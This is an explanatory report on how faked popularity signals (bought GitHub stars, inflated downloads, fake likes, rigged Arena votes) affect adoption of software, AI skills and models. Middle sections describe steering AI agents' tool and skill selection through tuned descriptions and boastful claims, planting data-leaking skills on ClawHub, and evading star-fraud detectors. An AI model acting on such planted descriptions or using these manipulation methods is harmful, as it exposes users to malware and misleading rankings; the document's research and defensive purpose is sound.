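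Shen and Sood excluded downloads by known bots and found that the stars had no detectable effect on the rest. They compared the groups a month later and at four more points over the following four months, and found no significant difference at any of them. The starred repositories also did not receive significantly more copies, suggested changes or problem reports from other developers.

In June 2023, Shen and Sood ran a similar test with downloads. They sampled PyPI packages at random and kept the 23,916 that had at least five human downloads. A script then downloaded 4,814 of these packages 100 times each, which raised the typical count from about 20 to about 100. After the script stopped, the gap between the treated and untreated packages stayed roughly constant, whereas it would have kept growing if the higher counts had attracted people. The treated packages gained slightly fewer downloads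 per day than the others.

The PyPI experiment could reliably detect an increase in average downloads only if it was about 86,000 per package, or 83% of the average, because a few packages with enormous download totals make averages very noisy. For the median, it could detect an increase of roughly one download per package. The experiment is therefore good evidence that 100 fake downloads do nothing for a typical package, but weak evidence about whether they occasionally help one package a great deal. That possibility matters for security because, as Shen and Sood point out, even one organisation adopting a harmful package could have serious consequences.

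The researchers offer two explanations for the lack of an effect. Developers have good reason to examine a package, since a bad one can break their own software. Many also know that stars are for sale and may discount them. Both explanations are plausible, but perhaps hardly anyone saw the numbers. PyPI's project pages don't display download counts, so a developer would have had to look them up elsewhere, for instance on pepy.tech. GitHub displays stars prominently, but the starred packages were only weeks old and the researchers kept the number of stars too low to get any of them onto GitHub's trending page, so few developers may have come across them.

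The researchers kept the doses small for ethical reasons, since neither the packages' maintainers nor their users had agreed to take part. A commercial campaign could buy far more stars and keep adding to them for months. The results don't show what effect such a campaign would have, or what would happen on a registry where the count determines which tools people see first.

### Two planted skills on ClawHub

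ClawHub was such a registry in early 2026, and two security researchers' demonstrations there had very different results from the Python experiments. In January, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill containing a deliberately harmless backdoor. The registry did not check for repeat downloads by the same person, so he could push the skill's count above 4,000, and it went to the top of the download chart. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment, according to The Stack, a technology news site. O'Reilly, who founded the security company Dvuln, said that users see a high count and "assume popularity equals safety", and that the site encouraged them to sort by downloads.

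By March, ClawHub was limiting repeated downloads, but researchers at the security company Silverfort found a way around the limits. *Hijacking trust* describes how they added code to a working skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. The code sent each user's name and network domain to Silverfort's server. ClawHub did not identify the skill as malicious. The researchers then sent more than 20,000 fake downloads, and within minutes the skill was first in its category. Over the next six days, Silverfort recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, some of them at publicly traded companies. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

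Neither demonstration had a control group, so it is unclear how many people would have found the skills without the fake downloads. Skills on ClawHub get some downloads even without help. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) found an average of 579 downloads per skill in a random sample of 3,000. O'Reilly or Silverfort could have measured the effect of the fake downloads by publishing two equivalent skills, inflating the count of only one, and comparing how many users each attracted.

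One user can also account for many executions. An agent that checks a calendar every hour could run the same skill 144 times in six days, so 27 such agents could produce nearly 3,900 executions. The executions came from more than 50 cities, which suggests that there were more than 27 users, but some executions may have come from other researchers testing the skill. Silverfort's code collected usernames and domains, so the company could probably have estimated the number of distinct users, but it published only the number of executions.

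Silverfort also has a commercial interest in the result. The same article promotes the company's identity security platform and ClawNet, its plugin that scans skills before OpenClaw installs them. This is a reason to be cautious about how Silverfort describes the danger, but not to doubt that the skill reached first place.

Despite these reservations, the fake downloads probably brought in many of the real users. Both skills were new, and both moved to the top of a list people were choosing from. In the Python experiments, the researchers changed a number but avoided changing what people would come across. The difference in results would make sense if much of a count's influence comes from how high it places a tool on the page. The ranked version of the music experiment also supports this explanation.

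### How a count reaches an agent

An AI agent looking for a skill also depends on lists. *Skill-Composer* (2026) counts more than 85,000 skills on ClawHub in November 2026, far too many for an agent to read each time it needs one, so the agent searches the registry and chooses from the results. Downloads can influence its choice by affecting those results, even if it never sees the count.

Silverfort tested this by asking an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the skill Silverfort had planted and explained that it had the highest score. The agent could see each skill's name, summary and score in the search results. The score depended partly on downloads and partly on how well the skill's text matched the request. Silverfort had inflated the downloads but had also written the text, so the demonstration can't show which of them led to the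 choice. Silverfort describes only one such choice, and models don't always explain their decisions accurately.

Saha and colleagues separated the two influences more carefully. They modelled a ranking like ClawHub's with this formula:

score = word match + meaning match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The word match measures whether a skill uses the same words as the search, and the meaning match uses a language model to estimate how similar their meanings are. The logarithm makes early downloads count for much more than later ones. If it is a natural logarithm, the first 579 downloads add 0.51 to a skill's score, while going from 579 to 20,000 adds only 0.28 more. A publisher faking downloads would get most of the benefit from the first few hundred.

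The researchers then tested whether a publisher could overcome a rival's popularity by changing only the text. They took 100 popular ClawHub skills and added a short phrase to each one's instructions, using an automated search to tune the phrase to likely queries. When skills were scored only on how closely their meaning matched the query, the altered skill beat the original in 86% of cases. Against 20 leading skills from the same category, altered skills reached the top three 56% of the time, compared with about 14% expected by chance.

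Including downloads in the ranking reduced this advantage but did not remove it. An altered skill with 579 downloads, the average, still outranked the baseline 74% of the time. The researchers also compared altered skills that had no downloads with the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. The altered skills ranked higher in 94% of these comparisons when the new skills had just appeared, but in only 40% an hour later, after the new skills had begun to collect downloads. In this formula, even an hour's worth of downloads can outweigh the effect of altered wording. These results are calculated rankings, and the researchers did not test whether people or agents would install the skills.

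The wording of a skill's description also affects which search result an agent chooses. Saha and colleagues gave four models pairs of skills that did the same thing and differed only in their descriptions. The models chose the skill with the reworded description in 77.6% of trials on average. Once an agent has several skills installed, it decides which one to use by matching the user's request to their descriptions, according to *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026). The registry's download count has no direct influence at that point, but a publisher can still put a popularity claim in the description.

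### Popularity claims in a tool's description

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested the effect of such claims. They took requests from a standard benchmark that each called for one tool, and gave the model two copies of that tool, identical except for an extra sentence in one copy's description. They then recorded how often the model called each copy with correct inputs. A model could call both, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

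Before testing any claims, the researchers checked what happened when the descriptions were also identical. GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the figures were 76.7% and zero. To cancel out this bias toward the first copy, the researchers ran every later test in both orders.

The table shows how often models used the copy with the added sentence, then how often they used the original. The last column averages the results for ten models, including the three shown.

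| Sentence added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | o4-mini | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 65% / 51% | 45% / 43% | 59% / 27% | 52% / 44% |
| Trusted by OpenAI | 62% / 48% | 45% / 43% | 76% / 9% | 55% / 39% |
| Actively maintained | 88% / 21% | 69% / 19% | 84% / 2% | 62% / 31% |
| Most effective; call whenever possible | 88% / 11% | 84% / 4% | 87% / 0% | 82% / 7% |

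Claims about the number of users had a modest effect on average. They made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B, while o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, used the supposedly popular copy about twice as often as the other. Claims of active maintenance and plain boasting had a much larger effect. When Faghih and colleagues combined several kinds of claim in one description, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited copy more than 11 times as often as the original.

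The size of the claimed number hardly mattered. In a smaller set of tests, GPT-4.1 favoured a tool claiming 10,000 users by 1.25 to 1, one claiming 100,000 by 1.29 to 1 and one claiming 10 million by 1.27 to 1. Claims of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 GitHub stars produced ratios of 1.18, 1.11 and 1.16. The model seems to have responded to the presence of a claim that sounded like a recommendation. If it had treated the number of users as evidence of quality, a thousandfold increase should have had a larger effect.

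Describing a tool as popular in words could also influence models' choices where numbers failed to. Adding a sentence that called a tool the most effective for its purpose led Qwen2.5-7B to favour it by 3.19 to 1. Adding "and widely recommended" to that sentence raised the ratio to 6.13 to 1. The extra words made little difference for GPT-4.1, with ratios of 4.41 and 4.51.

None of these claims were true, and the models could not check them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a publisher's wording, and a publisher can write that a tool has 100,000 users without faking any downloads. Faghih and colleagues suggest giving agents a trusted third party's records of how tools have behaved in use. That third party would have to prevent the kind of inflation that O'Reilly and Silverfort demonstrated.

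### Real counts in a mock shop

In an online shop, the site displays the ratings and review counts, and sellers can't simply write them in. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation shop and asked models to choose products from it. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, based on real Amazon listings. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They told the model to choose whatever would suit a typical person. Because the variation was random, differences in the choices must have been due to what the page displayed.

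The researchers fitted a statistical model to nearly 4,000 choices by each of three AI models. The table uses their estimates to show what would happen to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
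| Moved from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The number of reviews is the closest thing here to a download count, and all three models were more likely to choose a product with more reviews. Doubling the number had a modest effect, but download counts on a registry often differ by a factor of 100 or more. For GPT-4.1, the shop's badge had about the same effect as tripling the number of reviews. For Claude Sonnet 4, it had about the same effect as multiplying the number by 13, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 44. These last two figures are rough because they require extending the fitted formula a long way.

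The badge is a mark of approval from the shop, and the models responded to it very differently from advertising. If a registry awarded a similar badge based on downloads, a publisher who inflated the count could gain from the higher count, the badge and a better position.

Instructions helped only a little. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position, products at the top kept most of their advantage. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made the badge less influential, but some bias towards certain positions remained. The same problems appeared when the models received a plain list of data instead of a web page, a setup closer to how an agent searches a registry.

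The researchers also had an AI model rewrite the description of one product in each category and told it not to invent features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Only a quarter of the rewrites had a statistically significant effect, although a few raised the product's share by more than 20 points. These gains are much smaller than the ones Faghih and colleagues got from boasting. One likely reason is that the shopping agents could also see prices, ratings and reviews, while the agents choosing between tools saw only descriptions. The boasts were also much less restrained than the rewrites.

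The exact figures are already out of date, because GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are models from 2025 and agents in December 2026 run on much newer ones. A single update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. The general finding that models respond to such cues has held up across quite different experiments, including the one by Saha and colleagues in 2026, but the specific percentages may not apply to current models.

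None of these experiments gave an agent two skills with identical text and different download counts from the registry. Shen and Sood recommend a similar test for coding agents, with stars and downloads varied at random. It would be cheap and would avoid the ethical problem of misleading real developers. An agent that follows Vercel's rules on install counts should favor the skill with the higher count.

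A displayed count can therefore cause adoption, particularly on a site where the count affects what people and agents see first. These experiments can't measure how often this leads them to something harmful, because the researchers chose the products and decided which counts to inflate.

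## Observed attacks: bought stars, fake downloads and fake likes

In real attacks, the publisher of a harmful tool decides how popular it looks. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists sellers who charged about $0.10 to $2 per GitHub star in July 2024, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. Many promised delivery within hours or days. At these prices, a publisher could meet Vercel's threshold of 100 stars for $10 to $200.

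Some developers agree to star each other's projects instead of buying stars, and some companies have offered gifts to people who star theirs. GitHub forbids all of this. Earlier reports describe startups inflating their star counts to impress investors, programmers doing so to impress employers, and criminals doing so to spread malware.

### How a detector finds bought stars

He and colleagues presented the final version of their study at a software engineering conference in 2026. They built StarScout, a program that searched public records of the 326 million stars GitHub users gave between July 2019 and December 2024. A seller must either open new accounts for each order or reuse old ones, and StarScout looks for traces of both.

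To find throwaway accounts, StarScout looks for users who have starred only one repository and taken at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. Honest people sometimes open an account, star something and never return, so StarScout flags these stars only if a repository has at least 50 of them.

Accounts that a seller uses repeatedly tend to act in "lockstep", starring the same repositories at around the same time. StarScout searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories in which every repository received 25 or more stars from the group within a 30-day period. The 25 accounts and the period can differ between repositories. Unrelated users rarely produce this pattern, but a seller with a limited number of accounts and a delivery deadline can hardly avoid it. To find these groups, StarScout uses an algorithm that Facebook has used against fake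 likes. It starts from one repository and looks for the largest group around it, and it can miss some groups.

The two searches found about six million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories, with the lockstep search accounting for 4.93 million of the stars. Some of the repositories' owners had probably not bought any stars, because sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars ever received and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from 301,000 accounts. These smaller figures are better supported than the six million in the paper's title.

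To see how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues compared its results with a list of repositories from a known malware campaign. StarScout had found 688 of the 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of the 15,672 accounts that had starred them (76%). The test was fairly easy, since every repository on the list had more than 50 stars from suspicious accounts, almost the same minimum that StarScout uses. It doesn't measure how many smaller or more careful purchases StarScout misses.

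False accusations are harder to measure because outsiders can't tell for certain which stars are fake, so the researchers checked how many of the suspected repositories had disappeared. By January 2025, 90% of the 18,617 suspected repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. Something was evidently wrong with most of these repositories, but the problem may not have been fake stars, since GitHub also removes malware and pirated software. The test also can't confirm the suspicions about the remaining 10%.

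### What the stars promoted

He and colleagues could not inspect the deleted repositories, but many of their names included words such as "crack", "bot", "wallet" and "cheat". Surviving repositories with similar names contained malware, so the researchers infer that most of the deleted ones probably did too.

They then classified about 580 of the 1,783 survivors by hand. Of these, 23% were spam or phishing, and 17% were related to AI or language models. Many of the AI projects were code for academic papers or startup products. AI was the largest category of apparently legitimate projects, but only among the survivors. Scaling up the sample gives roughly 270 surviving AI projects, or about 1.5% of all 18,617 repositories, plus an unknown number among those deleted. The evidence against these 270 is also relatively weak, because they are still online and deletion would have supported the suspicion.

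At least one apparent AI project was a trap. For six months its files looked like a machine learning project, and a developer who inspected them would have found nothing wrong. Then someone added a link to malware. StarScout flagged 197 of the project's stars, and 175 of them were still on display after a year.

In July 2024, when the problem was most widespread, 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had suspected campaigns. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns ever appeared on GitHub's Trending page, according to an archive that covers five programming languages, and the researchers conclude that GitHub's method of choosing trending projects keeps most of them out. Only 229 had linked packages on registries such as npm and PyPI, and no other public package depended on most of those packages.

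### Whether bought stars attract real ones

To test whether fake stars bring in genuine ones, He and colleagues also compared the stars each repository gained in a month with the genuine stars it gained later, controlling for lasting differences between repositories. A 1% rise in genuine stars was associated with 0.36% more genuine stars the next month and 0.15% more the month after. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with only 0.07% and 0.03% more, and after that with about 0.04% fewer. The researchers conclude that bought stars help for less than two months and then become a liability, perhaps because visitors find little activity in the repository.

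The researchers acknowledge that their data are observational. An inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run the project badly, and the bad management, rather than the bought stars, could put people off later. The early benefit may also be smaller than it appears, because the study treats any star that StarScout did not flag as genuine. If a seller spread an order over two months and StarScout missed some of the accounts, the study would count their stars as genuine ones attracted by the fakes. *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, which assigned bought stars at random, found no detectable effect on downloads.

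The later decline should worry a startup that wants lasting users, but it matters little to a thief. About 84% of the repositories in the study were active for less than ten days. Many of them can't have influenced the estimate, because it uses 12,738 monthly observations, fewer than the number of repositories, and each observation required several months of history.

### Suspicious stars on AI agent frameworks

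A sudden rush of real users can look like fraud. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the stars of 15 well-known frameworks for building AI agents. They flagged a star if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was no more than seven days old, its profile was blank, and the repository received at least 50 stars in that hour. They regard a flagged share below 5% as ordinary noise, and three frameworks exceeded that threshold.

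| Framework | Account up to 7 days old | Blank profile | Busy hour | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 27% | 56% | 2% | 28% |
| AutoGPT | 3% | 28% | 61% | 17% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 1% | 25% | 23% | 6% |

For AutoGPT, coincidence would produce about as many flags as the researchers found. If accounts with blank profiles were no more common in busy hours than at other times, they would give 28% of the stars from those hours. That is 17% of all AutoGPT's stars, which matches the share flagged. The same calculation for OpenAI's framework gives 6%, which also matches. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, when demonstrations of it spread widely on social media, and genuine newcomers could easily account for its figures.

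Langflow's figures are harder to explain this way. More than a quarter of its stars came from accounts at most a week old, and most of the flagged stars came from accounts opened the same day. The blank profiles add little to the suspicion, since few people fill in a profile on their first day. Zhang and colleagues suggest that news of IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company may have attracted newcomers, and say that only further checks could show whether anyone coordinated the stars. In March 2026, Langflow had about 147,000 stars and its rival LangChain had about 130,000. Without the flagged stars, Langflow would have about 106,000 and rank below LangChain.

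### Accounts that star each other

On 1 December 2026, the security company JFrog reported a network of 1,559 GitHub repositories that advertised fake game cheats, along with 3,501 Hugging Face pages linked to them. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), the 1,557 accounts behind the repositories had given each other about 340,000 stars. That is roughly 200 per repository, twice the threshold in Vercel's rule, even though the repositories were only days old.

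The attackers uploaded the newest batch in 11 hours, about one repository every 30 seconds. Antipov (2026) reported the next day, in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, that Hugging Face had since blocked the pages JFrog had identified, but that it was not yet clear whether GitHub had removed all the new repositories. Nobody knows how many people ran the malware.

This network fits StarScout's definition of lockstep, since every repository received far more than 25 stars from the same group of accounts within a month. But He and colleagues designed StarScout to take in new data every three months, which is too slow for repositories that may cause harm within days. GitHub removed an earlier batch of about 500 repositories within days.

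Other fakes from the same weekend posed as AI tools. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine repositories named after models and programs that people run on their own computers, including Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and Langflow. They tricked users in much the same way as the game cheats, so the same people may have been responsible. InsiderLLM says such fakes use bought stars to reach GitHub's lists of popular projects. One warning sign is hundreds of stars but no watchers (users who ask GitHub to notify them about a project).

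Such mismatches stop helping once attackers fake the other numbers too. He and colleagues found that about 7% of the accounts in suspected campaigns mostly starred and forked (copied) repositories, and they believe that some sellers offer both services. In October 2026, the security company Island described 88 malicious repositories with faked stars, forks and development histories (Neely, 2026, *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*). When Island asked ChatGPT to recommend software for connecting to the shopping platform Shopify, one of the 88 was among its top suggestions. Island could not tell which features of the repository led to the recommendation. The attackers had kept the software's real functions, so ChatGPT may simply have matched its description to the request.

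### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a copy that an account called Open-OSS had uploaded to Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copy reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Its model card was almost identical to OpenAI's, except for an instruction to run a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

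The likes were almost certainly fake. Of the 667 accounts, 657 had names that look automatically generated. HiddenLayer found that 504 names consisted of a first name, a surname and some digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and some digits. HiddenLayer doesn't say how common such names are among ordinary Hugging Face users, but they would have to be nearly universal for this to be a coincidence. Some of the accounts also followed another publisher, anthfu, whose six repositories contained a nearly identical malicious script.

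There is less evidence about the downloads. HiddenLayer first called them "likely" inflated and later "almost certainly" so, but it published no analysis of the download traffic. The number itself is suspicious because it works out at nearly four downloads a second, close to the average for GPT-2, the most downloaded text-generation model in Sayed and Schuldt's snapshot. At its average rate, GPT-2 would collect about 290,000 downloads in 18 hours. A new upload from an unknown account would be unlikely to match that on its first day without artificial inflation. Inflating the figure would also have been easy, because Hugging Face counts repeat downloads.

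Some of the 244,000 downloads were probably real, since first place on the trending list would have attracted visitors, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether there were a hundred or tens of thousands. Hugging Face could estimate the number better by counting the distinct IP addresses in its logs. That estimate still wouldn't be the number of victims, because the malware harmed only people who ran the script on Windows.

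HiddenLayer does not explain how likes and downloads affect the trending score, so it is also unclear what moved the copy to first place. If likes weigh heavily in the score, a few hundred fake accounts may have been enough, and the fake downloads may only have made the page more convincing.

### A fake extension for the Cursor editor

In June 2025, a blockchain developer from Russia asked the security company Kaspersky for help after losing about $500,000 in cryptocurrency. *Code highlighting with Cursor AI for $500,000*, a report on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, traces the theft to an extension for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Cursor's extensions come from the Open VSX registry. The developer had searched the registry for "solidity", a programming language used on blockchains, to find an extension that colours code to make it easier to read.

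The fake extension came fourth in the results, with 54,000 downloads. The real one, whose description the attackers had copied, was eighth with 61,000. The developer went down the list and chose the first extension with a significant number of downloads. It didn't colour any code, but the developer assumed this was a bug and carried on working while the extension installed malware.

The fake extension's download count therefore influenced the choice even though it was lower than the real one's. It only had to be high enough for the developer to stop looking before reaching the real extension. Someone who filters by a minimum count, as Vercel's instructions suggest, could make the same mistake.

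Kaspersky gives two explanations for the ranking. The technical report says that Open VSX combined several factors, including ratings, downloads, verification and how recent the last update was. The fake's last update was on 15 June and the real extension's was on 30 May, and the report says this outweighed the difference in downloads. In a press release, Kaspersky (2025) says the attackers got the higher rank by inflating the fake's downloads to 54,000. Downloads alone can't have put the fake ahead, because the real extension had more. The inflated downloads may still have been necessary, since a recent update might not have lifted an extension with only a few hundred downloads to fourth place. Neither document gives the weights that Open VSX used, so we can't tell how much each factor mattered.

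Open VSX removed the fake on 2 July, and a day later the attackers published another. They called it "solidity", like the real extension, and gave the developer's name as "juanbIanco", with a capital I in place of the lowercase L in the real developer's name, juanblanco. The two names look identical in Cursor's font. The new fake soon showed about two million downloads, about 33 times as many as the real extension, yet it came eighth in the search results, one place below the real one. It was presumably also the more recent of the two, so both earlier explanations look incomplete, and something else, perhaps ratings or verification, must have counted against the fake.

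The two million downloads are also better evidence of inflation than the 54,000. They accumulated within a week, since the new fake appeared on 3 July and Kaspersky announced its removal on 10 July. The real extension had only 61,000 downloads in total. The technical report says the 54,000 figure was probably inflated, but the press release states the inflation as fact.

### What detectors and case reports miss

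StarScout examined nearly all public activity on GitHub, so it can show roughly how common crude fraud is, but careful buyers can escape detection. A project with 10,000 genuine stars could buy 1,000 more without entering the final count, because the bought stars would make up less than 10% of its total. Sellers can also make their accounts behave more like real people. The StarScout researchers cite work in which sellers of Facebook likes evaded similar detectors this way, and about 15% of the accounts in their own data also published code or created repositories. The researchers could not always tell whether those accounts belonged to real people. StarScout's count of 18,617 repositories with bought stars may therefore be well below the true number. It also includes some innocent projects, about 180 even if StarScout is right 99% of the time.

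Case reports can explain how an attack worked and what damage it did, but not how common such attacks are. Kaspersky learned of the fake extension because a victim who had lost $500,000 asked for help. Someone who lost $50 might never have found out why. HiddenLayer found the copy of Privacy Filter when it was already among the most prominent models on Hugging Face, whereas a malicious model with 30 downloads could go unnoticed for much longer. Published cases therefore probably exaggerate how often malicious tools have high counts.

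The companies that publish these reports also sell protection against the attacks they describe. The academic study is tied to such a company too, since one of its authors works for Socket, a security company that uses StarScout to warn customers about suspicious packages. Socket's figures are not especially alarming, though, as it issued these warnings for 283 of about two million lists of the components in its customers' software.

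Neither kind of evidence shows how many people installed something harmful because of a fake count. Researchers would need to know how many downloads were fake and how many people would have installed the tool anyway. The researchers who planted skills on ClawHub knew roughly how many downloads they had faked. Only the attackers are likely to know that number for the copy of Privacy Filter and the Solidity extensions, though Hugging Face and Open VSX may be able to estimate it from their logs.

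## Leaderboard rank: how votes can be manipulated and what they leave out

A leaderboard vote is harder to fake than a download, because the voter isn't supposed to know which model the vote will help. The best-known leaderboard of this kind, Arena, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors choose between two anonymous answers or declare a tie, and only then learn which models wrote them. They can also compare models they pick by name, but Arena excludes those votes from the ranking.

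Developers have good reason to want a high rank. Companies use the results to market their models, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, and investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

### How votes become scores

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the probability that a voter prefers A is

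1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. If A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, the formula puts A 100 points ahead. If B is also 100 points ahead of C, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Arena chooses the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

Measuring a small gap takes many votes. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, the 95% range for its true lead runs from about 30 to 180 rating points. If it wins 6,400 of 10,000, the range narrows to about 93 to 107.

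### Votes from people who recognise a model

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models stay anonymous. The researchers collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognise each model by the words it used. With the most revealing kinds of prompt, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. Someone who can recognise a model can vote for it whenever it appears.

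The researchers then simulated such voting on top of about 1.7 million real past votes. Moving an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took 696 dishonest votes. The attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast them, because each of the 129 models appears in only about 1.6% of pairs. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts. Models near the bottom have fewer genuine votes, and moving them up a few places took, on average, only about 30% as many dishonest votes.

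*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could succeed with far fewer prompts. All the scores come from a single calculation, so a vote between two models can slightly change the position of a third. In simulations, an attacker who voted on every pair, not only those containing the favoured model, could improve that model's rank with hundreds of votes. In one demonstration, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it up by one. The paper counts every pair the attacker sees as a vote, so the comparable figure from the other study is its 45,000 prompts, not its 696 votes.

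Neither team ran its experiments on the live site. Chatbot Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking, though a successful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

Both teams warned the site in the late summer of 2024. The site already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote, looked for suspicious voters and threw out votes when an answer gave away the model's name. While working with Huang, Nasr and colleagues, it began adding logins and more tests to keep out bots. The researchers estimated that without such defenses the attack would cost only about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier.

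The researchers also proposed rejecting prompts that someone had already used, which would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, or about $99,000 for the 45,000 prompts needed to move the second-placed model to first. But a developer may have easier ways to recognise its own model, so this defence would work better against outsiders than against the company with the most to gain. In the researchers' tests, statistical checks caught careless attackers but missed those who otherwise voted like other users. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores helped expose these attackers but made the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

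### Publishing the best of 27 variants

A developer can also improve its rank without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models and found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once under code names. Meta had 27 variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. A company could see all the scores privately and publish only the best-scoring model.

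Publishing only the best score from 27 variants raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true score plus some chance error, whose typical size is called the standard error. Any one variant has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than two standard errors above its true level, so the chance that all 27 do is 0.977^27, or a little over half. The best score is therefore more than two standard errors too high in nearly half of cases, and about 2.0 standard errors too high on average.

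How many points this adds depends on how many votes each variant received. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, one standard error is about 11 points, so publishing the best of 27 variants adds about 22 points. With 3,000 votes, it adds about 13. A model with a 13-point lead wins only 52% of the time, but the models near the top are often so close that 13 points can change their order.

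Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. When they submitted two variants of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from this noise. LMArena estimates that the best of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 variants, so the two sides roughly agree on the size of the gain.

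LMArena disagrees more with Singh and colleagues about a simulation that found much larger gains. The paper reports these gains inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena says the researchers chose the spread between variants arbitrarily, so the result isn't evidence about the real site. It adds that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This defence is reasonable if "better" means more popular with voters, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a company that picks the most popular of 27 variants may also be picking the most flattering one.

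Meta's leading entry was a special version of Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators, who said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The operators said they would add the version available on Hugging Face as a separate entry and tighten their rules. Until then, anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of its rank got a different model from the one that was ranked.

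Singh and colleagues call private testing an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. However, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, had already announced in March 2024 that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. LMArena says that anyone may test several variants if the site has room, and in its reply it promised to say so explicitly in future. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since many of the study's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena's business depends on people trusting its rankings.

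The study also found that large companies received most of the data from the site. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%. This data could help companies train models specifically for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and has an AI model judge the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena-like questions, but not how far its rank on the live site would rise.

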